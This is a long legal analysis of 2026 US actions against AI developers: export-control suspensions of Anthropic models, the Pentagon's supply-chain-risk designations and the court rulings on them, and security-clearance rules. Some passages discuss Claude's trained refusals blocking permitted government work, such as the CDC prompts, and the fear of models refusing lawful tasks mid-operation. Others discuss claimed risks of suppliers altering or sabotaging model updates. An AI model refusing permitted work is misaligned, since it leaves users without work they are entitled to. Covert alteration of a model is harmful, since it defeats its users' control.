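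Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best case for the order. If officials believed that the flaw could give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the release at once and argue about the technical merits later. Four House members, two from each party, were less sure. In a letter of 18 June, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard, who could restore access, and by what criteria.

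Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick, while Amodei took a hands-off role, which Fortune (2026) says helped reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with a new safeguard against the technique in Amazon's report. The safeguard passes any blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic admitted that users would find this frustrating.

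In return, Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the government and to work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. It also gave selected government partners more early access to both models. No statute requires Anthropic to keep these commitments, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke them or if circumstances changed. Commerce can do this by sending another letter.

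OpenAI had meanwhile delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. This weakens the suspicion that officials were merely pursuing a grudge against Anthropic. But that request came before launch, whereas the government gave Anthropic an order after hundreds of millions of people had access.

### Is using a model an export?

Copying Claude's weights to a German data centre would plainly be an export, and letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco copy them would be a deemed export. Commerce's legal difficulty was that when a customer in Berlin uses Claude, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and it is much less clear whether that use counts as either.

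The regulations define a deemed export as a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it reveals nothing. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. This exclusion suggests that the possibility of laborious extraction isn't enough. Commerce might argue that users can "distil" a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training a rival on the answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But distillation is laborious too, so the same reasoning would seem to apply.

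Rozenshtein suggests a better theory for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include some software for cyberattacks. An answer that helped a foreigner build such software might therefore be a controlled export. This could justify an order to block that kind of answer. It can't easily justify cutting off a foreigner who wants help with a recipe, unless the filters are so poor that only a complete ban would work. Whether they were that poor was the point in dispute.

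In January 2026 the House tried to close this gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, but the bill has not become law. BIS had urged Congress to pass it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That request makes it harder for BIS to argue, as it now does, that it already has this power. But a court shouldn't give an unfinished bill much weight, since legislators sometimes clarify powers that an agency already has.

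### When foreign staff suddenly need licences

The law is much firmer on researchers who handle the weights. Suppose a developer in San Francisco has 1,000 technical staff, 300 of them on temporary work visas. It receives a letter requiring a licence to release the weights and source code of its newest model to any foreign national. The company has to cut off the 300 visa holders' access that day. Permanent residents and people with asylum keep theirs, because the rule doesn't treat them as foreign nationals. The company can restrict access more precisely for staff than for customers because it already knows its employees' nationalities.

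The company then applies for licences. The Commerce Department treats releasing the weights to a researcher as an export to the country of the researcher's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, so the company will probably get a licence for him, but it probably won't get one for a colleague with only Chinese citizenship. Even easy cases may take weeks. The company also needs licences for staff in its London office, because sending them the weights is an ordinary export.

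The 700 remaining employees can legally keep training the next model, because work by Americans in an American data centre is not an export. In practice, training may stop even without an order if the 300 missing employees include the few people who know how to keep a large run stable. Rozenshtein noted that such a control can also shut out the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

Staff who only query the model are a harder case because, on the company's reading, they receive no technology. A cautious company will cut them off anyway, because wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, as they do under IEEPA. Anthropic's foreign employees waited two weeks to regain access to Mythos 5. If a lockout lasted longer, rivals could hire such employees away. Greenberg Traurig warned that the same problem affects a developer's business customers, whose foreign employees may be using a restricted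 model.

### Chips, clouds and a share of the revenue

Commerce can also put pressure on a developer through its suppliers. The November 2026 rule that removed the weights entry created a new control on advanced chips in data centres abroad. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or about twenty other places. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this amount to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a small number by the standards of frontier AI. Operators also need authorisation to switch chips they have already installed to serving such companies. Data centres that served them before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

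Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for the restricted companies. An American developer that rents a data centre in Ireland and sells its service to a Chinese carmaker's European subsidiary could therefore create a licensing problem for its host. BIS presumes that a supplier knows of a violation if the data centre won't provide enough information, so hosts will want to know who the developer's customers are.

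Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. BIS can also send letters to specific companies under the data-centre rule when it sees an unacceptable risk of the restricted use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Such a letter would look like a pretext if the developer had no Chinese customers. The rule also governs what happens to chips after export, so it gives BIS little power over a data centre in Texas.

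WilmerHale doubts that the Act authorises all of this, because BIS had long advised cloud companies that selling computing capacity was not an export. The government's best answer is that it is regulating the use of hardware it already controlled when that hardware left the country. This position is stronger than the one Commerce took in June, when only questions and answers crossed the border.

The US government has even charged for export licences. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in exchange for licences. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to China for a 25 per cent share. In January BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made case-by-case approval possible. That same week Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced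 chips, which would apply to H200s made in Taiwan and shipped to China through the United States.

Under the Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a harbour charge on exporters was a tax rather than a fee, because it depended on the value of the cargo and not on how much the exporter used the port. A charge set as a percentage of sales has the same defect. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids fees for processing licence applications. The government can argue that the companies agreed voluntarily, and that an agency free to refuse a licence may charge for granting one. The second argument resembles one that Chief Justice Roberts rejected in *Learning Resources*, that a power to ban imports includes a power to tax them.

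The tariff is easier to defend because it is formally a duty on imports and rests on a trade statute. A challenger would have to persuade a court to consider which goods it was meant to cover, not just its legal form. The companies best placed to sue would rather make the sales, so a legally doubtful arrangement may last for years. If Commerce offered an AI company a licence to serve foreign customers in return for a share of its subscription revenue, government lawyers would probably argue that a service is not an "article". They would then have to explain why the government can still restrict the same service as an export.

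### Would a court have stopped the June order?

The export statute, as printed on govinfo, is exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public notice and judicial review. An earlier export law had a similar exemption, which left licensing decisions "final and unreviewable", according to ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure. A company can get a formal hearing before it has to pay a civil penalty, but only if it first disobeys and risks the penalty.

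A company can still argue that Commerce acted beyond its powers. The June order was vulnerable to this argument because the section on emerging technologies lets Commerce control technology that the government has already "identified" through a process with a notice and comment period. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed any such process for Anthropic's models. Government lawyers would point out that the same section, as printed on govinfo, allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required". They could add that other parts of the Act let Commerce notify companies individually.

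On an ordinary reading of the text, Anthropic would probably have won, at least on the breadth of the order. But the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the Administrative Procedure Act. Without that Act to rely on, Anthropic would have had only an ultra vires claim, and a judge might have thought Commerce's reading wrong, but not wrong enough for the claim to succeed.

Some of the best precedents for a constitutional challenge to these controls come from the 1990s fight over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that his source code was speech and that officials could not have open-ended discretion to license it in advance. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.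 In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said national security could justify some regulation, because code also makes computers do things.

Model weights are a weaker candidate for free-speech protection than source code, because people don't read them to learn what the developer thinks and developers of closed models don't publish them. A model's answers are a stronger candidate, because people do read them and the Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans have a right to receive even foreign propaganda. A customer might therefore have a better free-speech claim than the developer, especially against an order that covered answers on every subject. A narrow order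 against working exploit code would probably survive a challenge.

Anthropic could also have claimed retaliation, citing Hegseth, who celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. But Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, made the complaint, and Commerce made the decision, so Anthropic would have struggled to show that officials would have ignored the flaw in a friendlier company's model.

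Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June, dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Export cases often end this way. Bernstein's ended after the government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an arms exporter's appeal as moot because the State Department had stopped refusing its licences. The government also asked for dismissal of claims by people who wanted to publish files for 3-D printed guns, arguing that the department no longer regulated those files, according to the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023).

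A company that refused to drop its case could cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) as precedent. The Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the government had taken him off it, because officials had not shown they wouldn't put him back on it. Lutnick wrote that Commerce might reimpose its controls on Anthropic, which would make it hard for the government to argue the dispute was over.

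## Exclusion as a supply-chain risk: the Anthropic cases

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk twice, under two statutes with very similar wording. Judge Lin struck down one designation in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September. Anthropic won nearly every claim before Judge Lin but still can't do Pentagon work because it lost in the D.C. Circuit. The wording of the statutes partly explains this result, but the courts also read the same events differently.

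### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Congress passed the older statute, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("Section 3252"), in 2010 because it feared that a globalised computer industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. It lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, which are computer systems used for intelligence, for commanding forces or as part of a weapon. FASCSA followed in 2018, and its procurement section, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, gives a similar power to the heads of other agencies as well. The table draws on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for Section 3252 and on the D.C. Circuit's opinion, listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, for FASCSA.

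| | Section 3252 | FASCSA, § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage the product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it |
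| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond in advance or, if the matter is urgent, as soon as practicable afterwards |
| Reach of the exclusion | Contracts and subcontracts involving national security systems | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
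| Where the supplier can sue | A district court, under the APA | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under Section 3252, the secretary must also consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Judge Lin presumed that Congress did not require advance notice to the supplier because it expected most targets to be foreign actors without due-process rights.

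Neither statute lets an official bar a contractor from dealing with the supplier in its other business. The regulations under Section 3252 even exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract. A shipbuilder might therefore have to remove Claude from a weapons system it sells to the navy, but it could still use Claude to draft its advertising.

### From contract talks to two designations

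American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, while they were discussing a new deployment on the department's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which had always been part of its policy for Pentagon work. Between 4 December and 4 March, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

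At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised them and no vendor would have a veto over the department. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth said nothing about the models being unsafe or open to tampering.

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology at once. But he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner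 of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", although Anthropic itself would continue to serve the military for up to six months. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury announced the following Monday that it was dropping Anthropic's products.

The paperwork came afterwards, with Michael's four-page risk memorandum dated Monday 2 March and Hegseth's determinations signed the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems.

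Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Judge Lin granted her injunction on 26 March, and the D.C. Circuit refused a stay on 8 April. Judge Lin issued her final judgment on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit issued its judgment on 25 September. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The government issued a public order three days after its ultimatum and signed the formal determinations four days later. The order reached civilian agencies within hours, while the Pentagon gave itself about six months. The first court ruling came 27 days after the public order, when Judge Lin granted the injunction. The first ruling on the FASCSA designation came 36 days after Hegseth signed it. The California case reached final judgment 181 days after the public order, and the Washington case did so 206 days after the determination.

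The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under FASCSA remained in force throughout because the D.C. Circuit refused to stay it. Judge Lin's injunction mainly protected the company's sales to civilian agencies and its dealings with military contractors on non-Pentagon work. Her final judgment came five days before the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude.

### Judge Lin on sabotage and trust

Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto" over the military, and that this met the definition of supply-chain risk in Section 3252. Judge Lin held that the definition covers covert acts and hacks, not a position a company takes openly on contract terms. In 2010 the Senate committee wrote about counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

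In her March ruling, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026), the judge called it an "Orwellian notion" that the statute let officials brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. In August she held that stubborn bargaining and probing questions do not make a supplier an adversary, and that the Pentagon had no articulable reason to suspect Anthropic of planning secret sabotage. She did not rule out that an American company could be an adversary in other circumstances.

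The Pentagon also gave up its claim of backdoor access early in the litigation. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from model updates. To change a deployed model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before deploying it.

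Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version of Claude. Judge Lin replied that many computer suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only the Pentagon's claim that it could not trust Anthropic. She thought that if distrust alone were enough, the statute would no longer limit the secretary at all.

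She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered one, and his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed none. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic at the time, rather than the under secretary for intelligence.

The obvious milder measure was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to make that easy. The government answered that Anthropic could still be a subcontractor. This is a fair point, since Claude reaches the military mostly through other companies. But Michael had not raised it in his memorandum, and Judge Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules can keep debarred companies out of most subcontracts above $45,000.

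### Retaliation, notice and the contractor ban

Judge Lin had unusually direct evidence of retaliation because Michael had included Anthropic's public statements in his risk assessment. He wrote that the risk rose at each step as the company insisted on its terms, supposedly asked for a role in approving operations, and then acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers argued that Amodei's public statements were unlikely to be the real grievance, since the Pentagon had kept negotiating after he made them. Judge Lin thought the continued negotiations suggested the opposite, that officials would have made a quiet deal with Anthropic once they had punished it in public.

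She also relied on a concession by the government, which had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. She took this to mean that the company could not have avoided the sanctions by accepting the Pentagon's terms. This is the least convincing step in her reasoning. Officials might have lost trust in Anthropic because it refused a term they considered essential, and might still have distrusted it if it had then signed reluctantly.

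Judge Lin's ruling on notice drew on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, decided nine days earlier, in which the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have notified a company before labelling it a "Chinese military company". She saw no principled reason to give Anthropic less notice. She accepted that officials could often use Section 3252 without warning, since the target may be foreign or the danger urgent. But the Pentagon had filed its whole record publicly, so secrecy had not prevented notice. It also decided for itself when to put a new Claude model into service, so it had time to hear from Anthropic before acting on a concern about future versions.

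Hegseth's post banning contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban and argued that, for this reason, nobody should have taken the post literally. Judge Lin treated it as a final order because Hegseth had never withdrawn it, law firms had warned clients to reconsider their ties with Anthropic, and the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by declining to hire companies that ignored it. Accepting the government's argument would have allowed an official to avoid review by making an order so broad that no law could support it.

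President Trump was not a defendant, so Judge Lin ruled against the agencies that had carried out his directive. She found that the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they ordered an end to their use of Claude. She held that Anthropic was entitled to an injunction and to have its supply-chain-risk designation set aside, and left the terms to a separate order. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit had left a Pentagon label in place while the Pentagon repaired its procedure. Judge Lin refused to do the same because she had found that Section 3252 did not cover Anthropic's conduct in the first place.

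### The D.C. Circuit on "manipulate"

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. FASCSA does not mention adversaries, so the judges needed to find only a risk that "any person" might manipulate the product. According to the Associated Press story in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, they held that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national-security functions that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. They had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but they wrote that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

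They relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and on the fact that its restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. They also relied on a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

The emphasis on training matters because a trained model can refuse a task that the contract allows. The two restrictions at the centre of the dispute, by contrast, existed only in the usage policy, which Judge Lin found Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that the company trains Claude to respect values such as "individual privacy and political freedom". A model with those values might refuse to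 carry out lawful surveillance in the middle of an operation, and neither side could predict exactly when. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly.

The text supports this reading. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", which suggests that a supplier can manipulate a product without malice. In 2018 Congress also chose broader words than it had used in 2010, replacing "adversary" with "any person", and "subvert" and "degrade" with "manipulate".

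However, courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. After "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", "otherwise manipulate" may well mean similar underhand interference. "Extract data" also fits that pattern, since it describes what a spy does. People also don't normally say that a company manipulates a product by building it as promised.

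Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Clearinghouse's summary of the case wrongly reports that she argued Anthropic did fall within the definition. Her reading would still let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that hid a restriction or secretly added one after delivery. The Pentagon would have to handle openly declared restrictions through ordinary contracting, where it can reject them and buy from another supplier.

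### Urgency and causation

Hegseth's finding of urgency allowed him to exclude Anthropic before hearing its objections. The D.C. Circuit accepted this because the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given it a fair chance to object.

The urgency is hard to reconcile with what officials were doing that week. Michael thought he was close to a deal the morning after Hegseth signed, and the military planned to keep using Claude for six months. In April, according to news reports cited in Judge Lin's judgment, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. The government's best answer is that the military could not safely remove Claude overnight but could immediately stop contractors from building it into anything new, and that every week of delay would have meant more to remove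 later. That is a plausible reason for haste, but it hardly shows that the government could not have given Anthropic a few days to reply.

On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting greater regulation of AI. Judge Lin had asked instead whether officials were punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the Pentagon's demand. The majority's distinction does not fully answer her question, because officials who had tolerated years of lobbying for regulation might still have reacted in anger when Amodei published his refusal.

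### Different statutes or different facts?

The two rulings are compatible in how they read the statutes. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the San Francisco case, because FASCSA does not require a supplier to have a bad motive. If a higher court decided that Judge Lin had misread "adversary", the meaning of FASCSA would not change. The courts also reviewed different actions. Judge Lin reviewed the order to every federal agency and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the FASCSA exclusion.

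Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority disagree about how much the Pentagon's evidence was worth. The only refusal by Claude that Judge Lin discussed happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency. The ordinary commercial model rejected some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The D.C. Circuit majority counted such refusals as support for the Pentagon's fears. An episode with the commercial model is poor evidence about the less restricted Claude Gov, but it does show that a trained restriction can block legitimate government work that nobody meant to block.

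Judge Lin and the majority also described the overseas operation differently. In Judge Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about the use of Claude in the operation, and nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Amodei had assured the Pentagon before 27 February that the company had no objection. The majority saw the episode as a dispute that left the Pentagon uncertain.

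Michael gave another reason for concern in a declaration of 24 March. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. Judge Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander who imagined making that call during an attack would probably disagree.

Judge Lin's account of the incidents is more detailed, and it favours Anthropic because none of them ended in interference. But under FASCSA, officials can act on a risk without waiting for interference to occur. A judge could accept every fact she found and still uphold the Pentagon's prediction under that statute, especially while American forces were fighting.

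That reconciliation does not work for motive, because Hegseth signed both designations on the same day and the courts explained his reasons differently. The two explanations are slightly easier to reconcile because Judge Lin drew much of her evidence from the broadest measures. A cautious buyer might well keep an unreliable product out of its supply chain, but it would have no reason to forbid a caterer with an army contract from using that product for its payroll. The breadth of the February orders suggests a wish to punish more clearly than the FASCSA exclusion does on its own.

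At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao seemed most troubled by Claude's unpredictability and opacity, which neither side can fix. According to Bloomberg Government, Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions apply equally to Claude and the models that the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's rivals.

### How many suppliers could "manipulate" a product?

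Suppose a company supplies the army with online logistics software that locks any account with an invoice three months overdue. The company has designed its product to cut off the customer, openly and for a respectable reason. If the definition depends on what a supplier does and not why, it covers this company. It would also cover a drone maker whose aircraft are programmed not to fly near airports, or an office-software supplier whose update removes a feature that a military unit relied on.

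Officials would still have to find that exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. In these cases the army could pay the bill, ask for an unlocked drone or postpone the update, so officials could not easily make those findings honestly. But both findings depend heavily on officials' judgement, and a supplier in a heated contract dispute could not be sure that a court would correct a mistaken finding.

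The government replies that these suppliers differ from Anthropic in ways that matter to a commander. The army knows when its invoices are due and can always pay them, but it can't list in advance what a model trained on broad principles will refuse, and nobody can work this out by inspecting the weights. The army also depends on a frontier model for more kinds of work than it does on any single program. Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, thought Judge Lin had undervalued the uncertainty about refusals.

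Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* raises a related objection, calling Anthropic's terms "reverse regulation", in which a private company dictates how public institutions may use a critical technology. The essay accepts that usage restrictions are generally legal and common, but questions whether companies should use their leverage to settle basic matters of privacy and national security.

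This reply distinguishes Anthropic from the software company with the unpaid invoice, but not from other AI companies, which also train their models to refuse some requests. If trained refusals are enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any frontier developer, and in practice it would exclude those that rejected its terms. It could then use FASCSA to press companies for a product without usage restrictions, which Hegseth could not be confident of obtaining under the Defense Production Act. This pressure works best on companies that earn a lot from defence contractors.

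### Losses, and what contractors must do

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Military Times. The evidence before Judge Lin was mostly a forecast. The company expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers if all the measures took effect, in addition to the damage to its reputation.

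The losses documented in Judge Lin's judgment are much smaller. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen in the meantime, and that its federal contracts had not yet ended. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, however, the Pentagon cancelled its own contracts soon after the designation. Judge Lin gave the growth little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since March. She was right that the growth is weak evidence of what the full measures would have done.

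Since September, contractors have had to keep Anthropic's products out of their work for the Pentagon. They may still use Claude for commercial customers and civilian agencies, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not extend to the rest of the government and Judge Lin's judgment blocks the wider bans. The order of 5 March required Pentagon officials to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts, so subcontractors will find it in their contracts too.

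The difficult cases involve work already done with Claude. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members faced a "compliance crisis" and had no clear guidance on products that contained work done with Anthropic's help. If an engineer used Claude in 2025 to write part of a radar's control software, it is not obvious that the radar now contains an Anthropic product. The software runs without Claude, and Anthropic can't alter it, so the danger that FASCSA describes seems absent. A contractor that wants to be safe will stop using Claude on Pentagon projects, ask its subcontractors whether they use it, and keep a record of older code written with Claude. For a large company, this may cost more than replacing the model.

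Both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal against the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. case was still open in mid-November, a month after Anthropic asked for a rehearing. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would lose its remaining legal basis for the exclusion unless it got Judge Lin's judgment overturned. The Pentagon could still decline to buy Claude for itself, but to keep the model out of its contractors' work, it would have to negotiate with them one agreement at a time.

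## Facility security clearances

The Pentagon can also bar an AI company from classified work by withdrawing its facility clearance, which, despite the name, belongs to the company rather than a building. Anthropic got a Top Secret clearance from the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) after 18 months of vetting, according to Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's two usage restrictions were already in force, which the judge took as a sign that the Pentagon did not then consider the restrictions a security risk.

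### Getting cleared

A company can't apply for its own clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it because the company needs classified information for a contract or a bid. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then decides whether to grant the clearance, at least for Pentagon contractors. Under the rules in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the company must be American, have a record of lawful conduct and not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests". DCSA judges that risk itself, which gives it a lot of discretion.

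The company's senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all hold personal clearances. The government can therefore endanger the company's clearance by revoking one executive's. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* also notes this danger. If a change in circumstances puts the chief executive's clearance under review, the board can formally exclude him from classified matters for the time being and give his security duties to a cleared colleague. If he loses the clearance permanently, the company probably has to put someone else in charge of its classified work. It could move that work into a subsidiary with its own cleared managers, but DCSA may insist on clearing the parent company as well.

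### Foreign investors

DCSA also asks whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A foreign investor can have such influence without ever using it. The review covers more than shareholders. According to Sheppard Mullin (2016), the things companies had to disclose included directors who also worked for foreign interests, and foreign income of 30 per cent or more of revenue. An AI company with subscribers around the world could easily reach that threshold.

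If DCSA finds that a company is under foreign influence, it must treat the company as ineligible until protective measures are in place, according to the eCFR. Ownership by a foreign government is a listed factor, so a sovereign wealth fund is likely to get more attention than a private investor with the same stake.

If a Gulf state's sovereign fund buys a small stake in an American AI company and has no right to choose a director, a board resolution will probably be enough to address the foreign ownership. In the resolution, the directors declare that the fund will see no classified information and have no say over classified contracts, which places almost no burden on the company.

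If the fund can appoint a director but doesn't control the company, DCSA will probably want a security control agreement. The company then has to appoint at least one outside director, a cleared American with no other ties to the company or the fund. It also needs a permanent board committee to oversee security, which ISI's *How FOCI Boards Work* says is required under every remedy except a board resolution.

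A foreign fund that gains control can have a say in how the company is run under a special security agreement, but outside directors must outnumber its own. The government may also have to find that giving the company Top Secret and other especially sensitive information serves the national interest. The Pentagon's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) exempts some companies with owners in closely allied countries from that requirement. A company controlled by a Gulf fund would not qualify for the exemption, which would be a serious handicap if its models ran on Top Secret networks.

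The two harshest remedies take away most of the owner's power. Under a proxy agreement, the fund gives its votes to cleared Americans whom the government has approved. Under a voting trust, it also transfers legal title to the shares. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) describes both as "negating" foreign influence, whereas the milder agreements only "mitigate" it. The fund still gets the profits, and the company's engineers face fewer restrictions than under the milder agreements because the company no longer needs the special finding for Top Secret work.

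Sovereign funds hold minority stakes in the leading American AI companies, so a resolution or a security control agreement should normally be enough. But officials could demand more, for example by arguing that a fund's government also supplies the company with data centres and so has more influence than its shares suggest. That might be a genuine worry, or an excuse to reopen a settled question during a quarrel about something else. The company could convert the fund's shares to non-voting ones or find another investor, though either might take months. (CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, has separate powers over the investment itself.)

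In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending its foreign-influence rules to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, according to ISI. The rules would then affect AI companies that never handle classified information.

### How a company loses its clearance

DCSA can revoke a clearance if the company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, or can't comply with the security rules. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. For an AI company, that material might include model weights, because the government would probably treat a version of a model trained on classified documents as classified too.

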